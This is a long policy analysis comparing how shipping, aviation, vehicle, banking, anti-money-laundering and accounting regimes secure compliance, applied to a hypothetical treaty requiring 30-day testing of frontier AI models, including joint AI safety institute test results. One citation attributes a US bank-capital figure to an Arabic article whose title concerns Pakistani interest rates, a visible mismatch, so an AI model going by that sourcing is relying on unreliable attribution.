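The International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency with 176 member states, once had trouble bringing new safety rules into force. Under the 1960 treaty on the safety of life at sea (SOLAS), an amendment took effect only if two-thirds of the parties explicitly accepted it. Governments adopted several sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, but none took effect.

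The 1974 version of SOLAS introduced a three-step procedure called tacit acceptance for amending most technical rules. An amendment now takes effect unless enough states object, whereas before it took effect only if enough states accepted it.

1. The parties adopt the amendment in an IMO committee, by two-thirds of those present and voting.
2. Governments have a set period to object, normally two years and never less than one. The amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage.
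3. Six months later it binds every party that didn't object.

A party is therefore bound unless it objects in time. A legislature that wants to keep control has to watch the IMO's committees and tell its government to object before the deadline.

The tonnage rule gives a few countries great influence, because Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register over 40% of the world's merchant tonnage. If an AI treaty counted computing power the same way, the United States could perhaps block any update alone. That might persuade it to join, but other members would have to accept that the country with the most to regulate could veto the rules.

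Tacit acceptance also makes the adoption vote more contentious, because any country that doesn't object by the deadline is bound by the result. In October 2025 the IMO was about to adopt a price on ships' carbon emissions. The United States threatened the plan's supporters with tariffs, visa restrictions and port fees, and members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year.

### Inspection in port

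The country where a ship is registered, its flag state, certifies that the ship meets the IMO's rules. Some flag states do this badly, so the treaties also let port states inspect foreign ships. If inspectors find serious faults, they can detain the ship until the owner fixes them.

European countries and Canada coordinate their ship inspections under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, which began in 1982. They carry out roughly 17,000 inspections a year, and detained ships in about 3.8% of inspections in 2023, up from about 3% in 2019. Inspectors deliberately pick riskier ships, so these rates don't measure the share of all ships that are unsafe. A ship that is repeatedly detained can lose access to every port in the region.

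Shipowners gain little if their flag state stays out of the treaty. SOLAS and MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, require parties to give ships from non-parties "no more favourable treatment" than their own. A port inspector can therefore hold a ship to rules that its flag state never accepted, so shipowners have to comply if they want to trade, even though the treaty doesn't bind their flag state.

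This clause would be easy to copy into an AI treaty. Members could require the same tests of any model offered on their markets, wherever its developer was based, so a government couldn't protect its developers from the tests by refusing to join. This would partly solve the problem that the United States and China haven't signed the Call led by Finland and Norway, but only if members were willing to turn away American and Chinese models.

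### Stricter rules for ships

Countries can generally set stricter conditions than international rules do for ships that enter their ports. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which required new oil tankers calling at US ports to have double hulls. The IMO adopted its own double-hull rule two years later but also allowed alternative designs, which the United States didn't accept. The US law stayed in force and probably made the international standard stricter than it would otherwise have been.

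A country has less freedom over foreign ships that only pass along its coast. Under the law of the sea, it can't impose its own rules on their design, construction, crew or equipment unless those rules give effect to generally accepted international ones. Without this limit, a ship might have to meet a different design rule off every coast.

Shipping companies have also tried to defeat stricter laws in court. Tanker owners argued that an EU directive on pollution from ships punished accidental spills more harshly than the MARPOL treaty allowed. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice refused to test the directive against MARPOL because the EU wasn't a party to the treaty.

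In *United States v. Locke* (2000), the US Supreme Court unanimously held that federal law pre-empted Washington State's rules on tanker crews' training, English skills and watchkeeping. International agreements formed part of the background, but the pre-emption came from federal statutes.

### Vehicle regulations that a country chooses

The UN's 1958 Agreement on vehicles comes closest to pre-emption, but only for countries that choose to join. More than 50 parties, including the EU, Japan and Britain, write common regulations through a UN forum in Geneva. A new regulation needs a four-fifths vote, and then takes effect unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months.

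A party can choose which of the regulations to apply. If it applies the one on brakes, for example, and another party's authority approves a braking system under that regulation, it must accept that the system meets its own law. It can't demand another test or a shorter stopping distance. If it finds that an approved product doesn't conform, it can stop sales while it takes the matter up with the authority that approved it. To set a stricter rule, it must stop applying the regulation, which requires a year's notice.

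UN Regulation 155, on cybersecurity, is one of two regulations adopted in June 2020 that are especially relevant to AI. A manufacturer first needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for how it manages cyber risks. The authority then checks how the manufacturer applied that process to each vehicle type. ISO/IEC 42001 has no such second step. The EU made Regulation 155 compulsory for all new cars in July 2024, and Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan there because the car didn't comply.

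UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself within its lane. It originally allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and since 2023 has allowed up to 130 km/h. A country that applies the regulation must accept an approved system as part of the car, but can still decide through its traffic law when drivers may use it. Legislators could treat AI models the same way, accepting another country's approval to release a model while restricting its use in hospitals, for example.

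The agreement suits cars better than frontier models, though. Many authorities have decades of experience with brakes and lights, so one can reasonably rely on another's work. Few governments can test a frontier model well. If governments had to accept one another's approvals, a developer could apply to the least demanding authority.

### Why the United States stays outside

The 1958 Agreement relies on government approval before sale, which the United States doesn't use for cars. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration tests some afterwards and can order recalls. If the United States joined, it would also have to accept foreign approvals under any regulation it applied.

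The United States instead helped create a parallel agreement in 1998. Parties adopt its technical regulations by consensus, so a single vote against can block one. A government that votes in favour must start its domestic procedure for adopting the regulation, but can still decide not to adopt it. Parties do not have to recognise each other's approvals.

Washington would probably find this model more acceptable for AI as well, and it is very close to OpenAI's September proposal. It protects national law completely but lets every country ignore the result.

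### The test case under the three designs

Suppose an AI treaty copied one of these designs and its body adopted the 30-day standard. The country with the 60-day statute has joined the treaty, and a foreign developer has tested for 30 days and holds a certificate from its home authority.

| Design copied | Can the country keep its 60 days? | When may the foreign developer release? |
|---|---|---|
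| Aviation | Yes, for its own developers, if it notifies the difference | On day 31 if national law gives effect to the duty to recognise foreign certificates; otherwise after 60 days |
| Shipping | Yes, as a condition of entering its market | After 60 days |
| Vehicles | Only if it doesn't apply the regulation containing the standard | On day 31 if the country applies the regulation and its own law gives effect to foreign approvals; otherwise after 60 days |

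Under the aviation design, domestic developers might have to wait 60 days while their foreign rivals waited 30. The domestic developers would surely lobby for the shorter period, and the legislature could cut their 60-day wait even though the treaty allowed it.

### Models without a port or a runway

Aircraft and ships are easy to hold responsible compared with AI models. The Chicago Convention gives every aircraft the nationality of the country where it is registered, and no aircraft can be validly registered in two countries at once. A frontier model has no registration. A company based in one country might train it in a second and run it from data centres in a third. An AI treaty would have to say which government must certify the model, and the others would need a way to tell whether a service was using the certified version. Developers can also change a model after release, so the certificate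 would need to cover updates. (Another UN vehicle regulation, number 156, already requires carmakers to check whether a software update affects a car's approval.)

An inspector can stop a ship when it arrives in port. A government has similar leverage over a developer that sells access to its model, because it can fine the developer's local subsidiary or forbid local companies to buy the service. It can do very little once people have downloaded the model's weights.

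Market power also works differently in frontier AI. The FAA can press Mexico to hire inspectors because Mexican airlines need American passengers. The leading AI developers are mostly American and Chinese, and most other countries need the models more than the developers need any one of those markets. A small country that refused an American model might hurt itself more than the developer. The EU, or a group of countries acting together, would have a better chance of influencing the developer by refusing.

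## How do bodies without legal authority get countries to comply?

Three financial bodies have persuaded most of the world's governments to adopt their rules without a treaty or any power to compel them. The Basel Committee writes rules on bank capital, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) on money laundering, and the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) on company accounts. Governments adopt these rules because their regulators have promised one another to do so, or because they fear that foreign banks and investors will avoid a country that doesn't.

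These pressures work best on small and medium-sized economies. The EU has refused parts of the rules that its banks disliked, and the United States has delayed or declined entire sets of rules with few consequences.

### The Basel Committee's promise among regulators

Central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions meet in the Basel Committee to agree how much capital banks should have. Capital is mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Under its *Charter*, the Committee has no "formal supranational authority" and its decisions "do not have legal force", but members commit to putting its standards into domestic rules by an agreed deadline and to letting other members review the result. The standards are minimums, so a country may require more capital.

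The Basel Committee decides by consensus, so every member's regulators have accepted a standard before it is published. But these regulators can commit only their own institutions, not their legislatures. In 2010, for example, the US Congress ordered federal agencies to stop relying on credit ratings in their rules, although the Basel standards used such ratings to decide how much capital banks needed to hold against some assets. American regulators had to devise substitutes.

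Since 2012 the Committee has published assessments of its members. A team of supervisors from other countries compares a member's rules with the standards, and the Committee gives one of four grades, from "compliant" to "non-compliant". In December 2014 it graded the United States "largely compliant" overall but gave a lower grade to its rules on securitisation (loans packaged and sold to investors), where the ban on credit ratings had the most effect.

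In 2014, the Basel Committee graded the EU "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest grade. One of the main faults concerned derivatives, contracts that businesses use to protect themselves against changes in interest rates or currencies. Banks are supposed to hold capital in case the other party's credit worsens. EU lawmakers had exempted contracts with most non-financial companies and pension funds, to keep this protection cheap for them. They kept the exemption when they rewrote the rules in 2024.

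The grades have some effect, because governments often correct smaller gaps during an assessment, before the Committee publishes its grade. But the EU kept its exemption because important businesses wanted it and a bad grade carried no penalty.

### The American "endgame"

In December 2017 the Committee finished Basel III, the standards it had begun after the 2008 financial crisis. American regulators agreed to the final part of these standards, which US bankers call the "endgame". Members were supposed to apply it from January 2022, but the Committee postponed this to January 2023 because of the pandemic. At the beginning of December 2026 the United States still had no final rule implementing it.

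The Federal Reserve and two other federal agencies proposed new capital rules for large banks in July 2023. The plan would have raised the banks' capital requirements by about 20%, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *باكستان ترفع الفائدة 50 نقطة أساس إلى 12 % لاحتواء مخاطر التضخم*. The banks campaigned against it and got Republicans and dozens of Democrats in Congress to press the Fed to reconsider. In September 2024 Michael Barr, the Fed official in charge, outlined a softer version that would have raised the largest banks' requirements by about 9%. The agencies never formally proposed that version, and the work passed to officials chosen by President Trump.

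On 19 March 2026 the agencies proposed a package that Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) describes as a second full attempt to implement the 2017 text. The plan would cut large banks' capital requirements by about 4.8%. Its main new method for calculating risk would be compulsory only for the largest and most international banks (Debevoise, 2026). Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman, argued that banks would be "better positioned to support economic growth" (National Mortgage News, *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*). Barr, still a Fed governor, voted against the plan and warned that it would increase the risk to the financial system.

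The total reduction would be larger, because regulators have also loosened other capital rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* finds that the recent final rules and proposals would together lower required Tier 1 capital, the kind that best absorbs losses, by 5.6% to 7.9% from November 2025 requirements, depending on the type of bank.

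In late October the Fed was aiming to finish the rule by the end of the year. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that most large banks wanted a quick vote with support from governors appointed by Democrats, because a later administration would find a bipartisan rule harder to reverse. The views of other countries' regulators seem to have played almost no part.

A country whose rules exceed the Basel minimum can relax them and still comply, and American rules have long been stricter than Basel's in some respects. Lower requirements alone therefore don't put the United States in breach of the standards. The missed deadline is much clearer evidence of resistance.

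The delay also affected countries that had intended to comply. The EU applied most of the final standards in January 2025 but postponed the part on trading risks twice, until January 2027, so that its banks wouldn't face stricter rules than their American rivals. Britain delayed its package until the same month while it waited to see what the United States would do. An international standard for frontier AI could lose support in the same way if the United States accepted it and then didn't apply it.

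### How a country gets on the grey list

FATF puts much more pressure on governments. The G7 countries founded it in 1989 to fight the laundering of drug money, and it now issues 40 "Recommendations" on how countries should prevent money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It has about 65 people in Paris, according to Lawfare. Around 40 countries and regional organisations are members, but more than 200 jurisdictions have promised to follow the Recommendations, most of them through regional bodies. RUSI's *Financial Crime Country Lists in a Fragmenting World Order* notes that only a fraction of the countries subject to the standards have a say in writing them.

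FATF checks compliance through "mutual evaluation", in which officials from some countries examine another. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a working paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, set out the steps:

1. At least six months before the visit, FATF's secretariat agrees a timetable with the country. It also chooses a team of about five experts, including specialists in law, finance and policing.
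2. The country sends the team its laws, data and other evidence that its system works.
3. The team visits for about ten working days and questions officials.
4. The team drafts a report, outside reviewers comment on it, and the country can dispute the findings. This takes at least 27 weeks.
5. FATF's members discuss the report at a plenary meeting, which has the final word on its content.

The report grades a country's laws separately from their results. A country with poor enough grades normally gets about a year to improve. If it doesn't improve enough but agrees to a plan to fix the problems, FATF puts it on a public list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", known as the grey list. The black list is for countries, such as Iran and North Korea, that FATF considers a serious risk and that haven't fixed their problems.

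The grey list imposes no formal restrictions. FATF's rules require banks to make extra checks only for countries on its black list (Basel Institute on Governance, 2025). But others have attached consequences to the grey list. EU law requires banks to make extra checks on customers and payments connected with countries on the EU's own high-risk list, which largely copies FATF's. Many banks elsewhere also use the lists in their payment-screening software. When a country's risk rating rises, the software may stop a payment that used to go through automatically and send it to an employee to check, which is slower and more expensive.

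South Africa's experience shows how much a government will do to avoid grey-listing. FATF published a poor evaluation of the country in October 2021. By the end of 2022 South Africa's parliament had amended five statutes, including those on companies, trusts and charities, although no treaty required it to. FATF grey-listed the country anyway in February 2023, mainly because it wanted to see more investigations and prosecutions. South Africa then completed a list of 22 tasks and left the grey list in October 2025.

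### What grey-listing costs a country

Many governments are more confident that grey-listing scares off foreign money than the evidence warrants. The best-known case for this view, Morse's (2019) *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argues that banks and investors treat the lists as information about risk and so enforce FATF's judgments for it.

The largest estimate comes from an IMF working paper, Kida and Paetzold's *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021). They collected quarterly data on 89 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. Gaps in the data left 81 countries in the main estimate, 28 of which FATF had grey-listed. To separate the effect of listing from everything else that moves money across borders, such as US interest rates or a country's credit rating, they used an algorithm to select from 2,842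 candidate variables those that best predicted either capital flows or grey-listing. They then controlled for all the selected variables when estimating the effect.

The estimated fall in capital inflows around the time of listing averaged 7.6% of GDP, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.6% to 10.5%. Direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other flows such as bank loans each fell by about 3% of GDP or a little more.

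This figure is a percentage of quarterly GDP, so in a country that produces $100 billion a year, or $25 billion a quarter, the loss would be about $1.9 billion a quarter, not $7.6 billion. It covers only the period from three quarters before the listing to three quarters after. A simpler analysis in the same paper suggests that inflows drop sharply at the time of listing and then recover.

The estimate is also fragile. Only about 0.7% of the observations come from periods around a listing. When Kida and Paetzold narrowed the period to one quarter on either side of a listing, the estimate shrank to 4.8%. They could control only for factors they had data on, and a country with weak financial supervision may lose investors for the same reasons it gets listed. Some of the missing money may have moved through informal channels, though they found too little evidence of this to explain the whole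 fall.

Lagarda and Verastegui used a similar method with newer data and found a much smaller effect. Their data cover 86 countries, 45 of them grey-listed at some point between 2000 and 2024. Inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, or about $325 million to $650 million a quarter in the same imaginary country. They also found a sudden drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points at the moment of listing, which is harder to attribute to slower-moving problems. After a country left the list, inflows recovered only 40% to 70% of what they had lost. The harm was concentrated in developing countries and in those most open to trade and foreign capital.

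Other researchers re-examined Morse's estimate that listing reduces foreign bank funding by around 15% and found no clear effect. Her model used 656 quarterly observations, because most countries were excluded for missing data on variables such as interest rates. Dropping those variables barely changed the result within her sample, but it let the researchers use 2,680 observations. In the larger sample, the estimated fall shrank to under 3% and was no longer statistically significant. They also found no significant fall in direct investment, inflows into shares and bonds, or World Bank aid. They suggest that banks pay less attention to the grey list than governments suppose, because banks consult many other lists and buy detailed information about individual customers.

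Different control variables seem to explain part of the disagreement. In Lagarda and Verastegui's data too, the effect on bank flows is statistically insignificant without controls for conditions such as US interest rates. Grey-listing probably does temporarily cost some developing countries a modest amount of foreign money, but the 7.6% estimate is probably too high. Governments may still act to avoid a loss even if they misjudge its size. South Africa's parliament changed the law before the country had lost anything to a listing.

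### Accounting standards and the EU's veto

The IASB is a private board based in London. More than 140 jurisdictions require most of their listed companies to use its standards, known as IFRS, which set out how to report profits, debts and the value of assets. The EU has required them for the group accounts of listed companies since 2005, but only after it has endorsed each standard:

1. A private advisory group, EFRAG, examines the new standard and advises the European Commission.
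2. The Commission decides whether to propose it for use in the EU. The standard must give a true and fair view of a company's finances, serve the "European public good" and produce useful information.
3. A committee of member states votes on the proposal.
4. The European Parliament and the Council normally have three months to object.
5. If neither objects, the Commission adopts the standard as an EU regulation and publishes it in the Official Journal.

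European law therefore never follows the IASB's latest edition automatically, as it would under a dynamic reference.

The EU first used this power to change a standard in 2004. The standard, IAS 39, required companies to report derivatives and some other financial assets at their current market value. French banks complained that their reported profits would swing with the markets even when their business had not changed. In 2003 President Jacques Chirac took their complaint to the head of the Commission.

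In November 2004 the EU adopted IAS 39 but left out two parts. The first was an option to report almost any financial asset or debt at market value, which the European Central Bank and bank supervisors thought companies could abuse. The second was a set of restrictions on how banks account for protecting themselves against changes in interest rates, especially on customers' deposits. The IASB narrowed the option the next year, and the EU accepted the new version. The EU still omits the restrictions, though relatively few banks use the exemption.

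This carve-out permits but doesn't require a treatment that the full standard forbids, so a European bank can ignore it and comply with both versions. Banks listed in the United States have a reason to do so, because in 2007 the SEC, the US securities regulator, stopped requiring foreign companies to convert their results to American accounting rules if they used the IASB's full text. A bank that relies on the EU's version still has to convert its results.

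The EU's ability to refuse a standard also gave it influence over the IASB. In October 2008, as asset prices collapsed, European politicians threatened another carve-out. The IASB quickly changed its rules, without its usual public consultation, so that banks could stop reporting some assets at market value. The EU endorsed the change two days later. A standards body that depends on a large market's approval may weaken a standard to keep that approval, and a frontier AI body that needed American approval might do the same.

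### Why American companies don't use IFRS

The United States came fairly close to adopting IFRS. In 2002 the IASB and its American counterpart, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, agreed to bring their rules together. In 2008 the SEC published a plan that could have made IFRS compulsory for American companies from 2014. SEC staff studied the question until 2012 but did not recommend adoption, and domestic listed companies still have to use American rules.

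Switching to IFRS would have been expensive for thousands of US companies, and American regulators would have lost control over rules that many US laws and contracts refer to. The gain would have been small, because the EU has accepted accounts drawn up under American rules since 2008, so a US company can raise money in Europe without IFRS.

The SEC can still influence the IASB from outside. In September 2025, SEC chairman Paul Atkins suggested that the agency might reconsider its 2007 concession to foreign companies if the IASB lacked stable funding. Withdrawing the concession would burden foreign companies over a dispute about a body whose standards American companies don't use.

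### Compliance on paper

Countries find it much easier to pass the right laws than to enforce them. In 2022 FATF reported that 76% of the countries it had assessed had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012, but that most were doing poorly at making them work. Researchers posing as customers with obvious warning signs found that many banks, including some in leading financial centres, were still willing to serve them. Lagarda and Verastegui think the grey list does put pressure on countries, but they note that their results don't show any reduction in money laundering.

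Countries outside the Basel Committee can also adopt its rules without enforcing them strongly. Rebecca Engebretsen and Ricardo Soares de Oliveira describe "mock compliance" in Angola, which adopted international banking standards to reassure foreign banks and regulators but enforced them weakly. In accounting, Hans Christensen, Luzi Hail and Christian Leuz found in 2013 that compulsory IFRS made shares easier to trade in only five EU countries, all of which had strengthened enforcement at about the same time.

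If a frontier AI body graded national laws, a government could easily copy a 30-day testing requirement into its law, earn a good grade and never hire anyone able to check the tests. FATF's separate grade for effectiveness is a sensible way to address this, although it makes evaluations slower and grades easier to dispute.

### What separates compliance from resistance

| Dispute | Who would have paid to comply? | What did refusing cost? | Result |
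|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa and FATF | Banks, companies, trusts and the police | A place on the grey list and, it feared, foreign finance | Changed its laws, then its enforcement |
| EU and Basel's derivatives rule | Banks and their business customers | A bad grade | Kept its exemption |
| US and the Basel endgame | The largest banks | Very little | Missed the deadline and softened its plan |
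| EU and IAS 39 | Banks | Extra work for some banks listed in the US | Left parts out; the IASB rewrote one |
| US and IFRS | Thousands of listed companies | Almost nothing | Refused |

Compliance was expensive in all five disputes, so cost alone can't explain the results. It matters more whether the industry that pays also expects to suffer if the country refuses. South African banks faced new duties, but they also had a reason to want the reforms, because they needed foreign banks to keep handling their payments. Large American banks didn't expect to suffer if the United States rejected the Basel III endgame, and they lobbied against it.

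The largest economy can often ignore a standards body's verdict because others need access to its market more than it needs their approval. In 2016 FATF gave the United States its lowest grade on preventing criminals from hiding behind anonymous companies. Congress passed a law in 2021 requiring most small companies to report their real owners to the Treasury, and FATF raised the grade in 2024. In 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies created in the United States from the requirement. FATF has never grey-listed the country, and a bank that avoided American customers because of a bad report would mostly hurt itself. FATF is evaluating the United States again in the current round, according to the FACT Coalition, a campaign group.

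Poorer countries have noticed the difference. Afronomicslaw, a site on African economic law, complains that FATF has never listed major centres of financial secrecy such as Singapore and Luxembourg. More than a third of the world's least developed countries have been on the grey list, as FATF acknowledges in IFC Review. Since June 2024 FATF has given priority to richer countries and those with large financial sectors when deciding which countries to list. This policy is fairer, but it will make little difference until FATF lists a country that could retaliate.

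Frontier AI looks more like the endgame than like South Africa's reforms, because the companies that would pay for longer tests are few, rich and mostly American. A bad grade for US testing law would probably change little unless customers or insurers avoided American models, or governments added their own penalties.

If a body like any of these three issued the 30-day standard from the test case, the developer would still have to wait 60 days, because the country's own statute would be the only applicable law. If the standard were a Basel-style minimum, the country would get the top rating for compliance. With a procedure like the EU's for accounting standards, it could adopt the testing methods and leave out the 30 days. A country that required only ten days would face pressure from abroad, and the strength of that pressure would depend on whether anyone stopped buying its developers' models.

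## Must one country accept another's certificate for an AI model?

A country has to accept a foreign certificate for an AI model only if it has promised to, in a mutual recognition agreement or in its own law. WTO rules push governments towards accepting foreign test results, but each government can first decide whether those results are as reliable as its own. That would be hard to decide for a frontier model today, because no finished international standard deals specifically with testing such models, and government institutes that tested the same model have sometimes got quite different results.

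### Who stands behind a certificate

A developer that wants a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI work, hires a certifier, usually a private company. The certifier's auditors read the developer's policies and risk assessments, interview staff and look for evidence that people follow the procedures. If the auditors are satisfied, the certifier issues a three-year certificate and checks again at least once a year.

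ISO/IEC 42006 sets additional requirements for firms that certify to 42001 (ISO, 2025). One clause, reproduced in the Indian accreditor NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), bars certifiers from advising their 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. This removes one conflict of interest but leaves another, because the developer still chooses and pays its certifier.

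Accreditors, such as UKAS in Britain and ANAB in the United States, check that certifiers are competent and impartial. Accreditors also evaluate one another, and those that pass can sign an arrangement to recognise each other's work. The IAF used to run such arrangements mainly for certifiers, and ILAC ran them mainly for laboratories. Global ACI replaced both organisations in January 2026, according to its *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations* (2026). Certifiers will replace the old marks with a new one as it becomes available in each country. ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation* gives 1 January 2029 as the expected end of the changeover, though it could be later.

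IAF's *MLA Member List* (2025) gives two meanings for recognition among accreditors. Certificates are "equally reliable" if the certifiers follow the same rules, and "equivalent" if the certified companies or products also meet the same standard. Neither term means that the standard is strict enough to satisfy a particular country's law.

UKAS describes the system as "accredited once, accepted everywhere", but certifiers don't seem to rely on this entirely. In March 2026 the British certifier BSI (2026) announced that it had added American accreditation for 42001 to its British and Dutch ones. It probably wouldn't have needed three if every customer accepted one, though certifiers also have marketing reasons to hold several.

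The arrangement binds the accreditors that signed it but not governments, so Global ACI wants governments to write it into their own rules. Its *Communication to Regulators about Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* (2026) offers a model clause requiring certificates to come from certifiers whose accreditor has signed the arrangement "for the relevant standard and scope". A country that copied this clause into its 60-day statute would let foreign testers do the testing, but it would still decide what they had to test and for how long. A 2008 EU regulation goes further by requiring national authorities to accept certificates backed by another member state's accreditor, if that accreditor has passed its evaluation.

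### Why a certified company can have an untested model

ISO/IEC 42001 requires policies, roles and risk controls "instead of assessing a single tool", according to *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025), a paper about Canada's first accredited 42001 certifier. Each company also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so one developer might refuse to release any model that gives useful help with biological weapons, while another sets a looser limit. Both could be certified if they followed their own procedures.

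The certificate is still useful to a foreign regulator because it suggests that somebody at the company is responsible for AI risks and keeps records an investigator could request. But a certifier can issue it without anyone measuring what the company's newest model can do.

In 2024, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* found that standards bodies had more work left to do on measurement and product testing than on management. Two early-stage projects now address parts of this gap.

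Singapore proposed the first, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on testing generative AI. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) presented it in April as the first international standard of its kind. National bodies had already finished voting on the proposal by June 2025, according to *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8* from ISS, the Serbian standards institute. The standard is meant to make tests easier to reproduce and compare (MLex's *Singapore proposes global standard for generative-AI testing* (2026)). Its methods include red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

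As of December 2026, the latest known stage of 42119-8 in ISO's catalogue is 20.00, which means a newly registered project. A working group has prepared a draft. Work began in September 2025, according to DIN's German project page, *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8*, so the usual 36 months would run until September 2028. The result will be a technical specification, which needs less agreement than a full international standard. It will cover only systems that take text and return text. Frontier models increasingly act as agents, using tools such as email and databases to carry out tasks, and a test of their written answers could miss what they do with those tools.

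The second project, INCITS 594202x, is American. On 16 June 2026, ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited people to join a committee writing a framework for risks specific to frontier AI, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. No draft appears to have come out by December. The project's subject is much closer to frontier safety than 42001's, but because it is a framework for managing risk, it may again cover a company's procedures more than the results a model must achieve. As a US standard, it would also need a separate ISO or IEC process to become international.

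### What happened when institutes tested the same model

The joint tests by the network of government AI institutes are the best available evidence on whether one country could rely on another's results. The first compared the American, British and Singaporean institutes in late 2024, using Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports the results. In June 2026 the Singaporean and South Korean institutes published their own comparison, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026).

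| Test | Scores | Main reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| School maths problems, Llama 3.1 405B | Singapore 89.9%, UK 94.8%, US 96.4% | Software settings |
| Reading comprehension, Llama 3.1 405B | UK 73.3, Singapore 77.5, US 82.7 (out of 100) | Different instructions to the model |
| Office and customer-service tasks with private data, an unnamed model | South Korea 35.0%, Singapore 58.3% | Probably the separately built test systems |

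The gap in maths arose because the institutes had set different limits on how much working the model could write out, and their software picked out its final answer differently. After they shared their code and fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

The gap in reading arose because the American team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two teams kept theirs basic. Both approaches are valid. A regulator worried about weapons would want to know the most that a skilled user could get out of a model, while one worried about everyday errors would want to know how well it works for ordinary users. If a certificate gives only a score, a foreign regulator can't tell which of these was measured.

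Singapore and Korea tested three models on 12 everyday tasks, such as helping new employees settle in, with no one attacking the system. They used the same scenarios and the same AI model to grade the results, but each country's institute built its own test system. The table shows the share of runs in which one model did everything correctly and handled private data safely on the six tasks Singapore designed. If a law had set the pass mark at 50%, this model would have passed in Singapore and failed in Korea.

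Both institutes found that this model handled data safely in at least 98% of those runs, so they disagreed almost entirely about whether it had done the job correctly. Each figure comes from only 60 runs, so chance may explain some of the difference. But on the six tasks designed in Korea, the two institutes also disagreed about which model was the most accurate.

Baek and colleagues also found that a weak model can look safe, because an agent that fails early never reaches the step at which it might leak something. They counted how often this happened. For one model on Korea's tasks, run in Korea's system, almost a fifth of the safety questions could not be answered.

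Grading is another source of disagreement. Tests of agents produce long records, and institutes often use an AI model to grade them. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* describes a July 2025 test with about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. The two grading models disagreed with human graders in about 23% and 28% of cases, and they were more lenient for most languages.

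The same exercise included cybersecurity tests, and 13% to 40% of the tasks that the models failed had faults in the test environment. A model could therefore look less dangerous than it was because its testers' software was broken. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, found no significant effect from rewording the instructions or removing one of the agent's tools. Raising the randomness setting clearly lowered one model's performance but not the other's.

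These problems are fixable, and the institutes have started on them. The network's first guidance covers how outside testers can keep their settings and scoring comparable, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Secrecy will be harder to deal with. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible, but accepts that testers should withhold sensitive material on biological or cyber threats. Foreign regulators will therefore have the most trouble checking the tests that matter most for frontier AI.

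### What the law on recognition requires

Article 6 of the WTO's TBT Agreement requires governments to accept foreign conformity assessment results "whenever possible", even if the foreign procedures differ from their own. The duty applies only if the importing government is satisfied that those procedures give equivalent assurance. That government must take accreditation into account as a sign that a foreign laboratory is competent, but it can ask for talks before accepting results, and can limit acceptance to laboratories that the other government has designated.

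Given the gaps between institutes, a government could reasonably say it isn't satisfied yet. Its case would be weaker if it refused a foreign laboratory that used the same tests, settings and scoring as its own. Like the other TBT duties, this one covers only goods. If access to a model counts as a service, WTO rules allow governments to recognise foreign certification of suppliers but don't require it.

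Governments that want a firmer duty sign a mutual recognition agreement. In the usual kind, each country accepts the other's testers but keeps its own rules. Under a 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States, for example, a European laboratory can test telecoms equipment against American requirements, and American regulators accept the result, so the manufacturer avoids a second round of tests abroad.

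Mutual recognition can be difficult. In the 1998 agreement between the US and the EU, the parts on electrical safety and medical devices never worked fully. The part on medicine factories, which the two sides rewrote in 2017, does work, but the US Food and Drug Administration first had to assess the inspectorates of all 28 countries then in the EU, which it finished only in 2019. An agreement on frontier models would need similar preparation, and few countries have an institute that another government could assess.

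A rarer kind of agreement recognises the other country's rules as well. Since 1998, businesses have generally been able to sell in Australia any goods they can legally sell in New Zealand, and vice versa, even if the two countries' requirements differ. The arrangement has exemptions, including temporary ones for threats to health and safety. It comes closest to letting one country's standard displace another's, and it works between two neighbours with similar laws and a long history of trusting each other's officials.

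### Two approvals that other countries trusted

The French company PIP sold breast implants throughout the EU with a certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier. EU law let a manufacturer sell in every member state after one certifier had approved its quality system and design documents. TÜV Rheinland made eight announced visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008. It never examined the company's business records or had an implant inspected. PIP was filling most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone, which staff hid before the visits. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. By then, about 300,000 women around the world had PIP implants.

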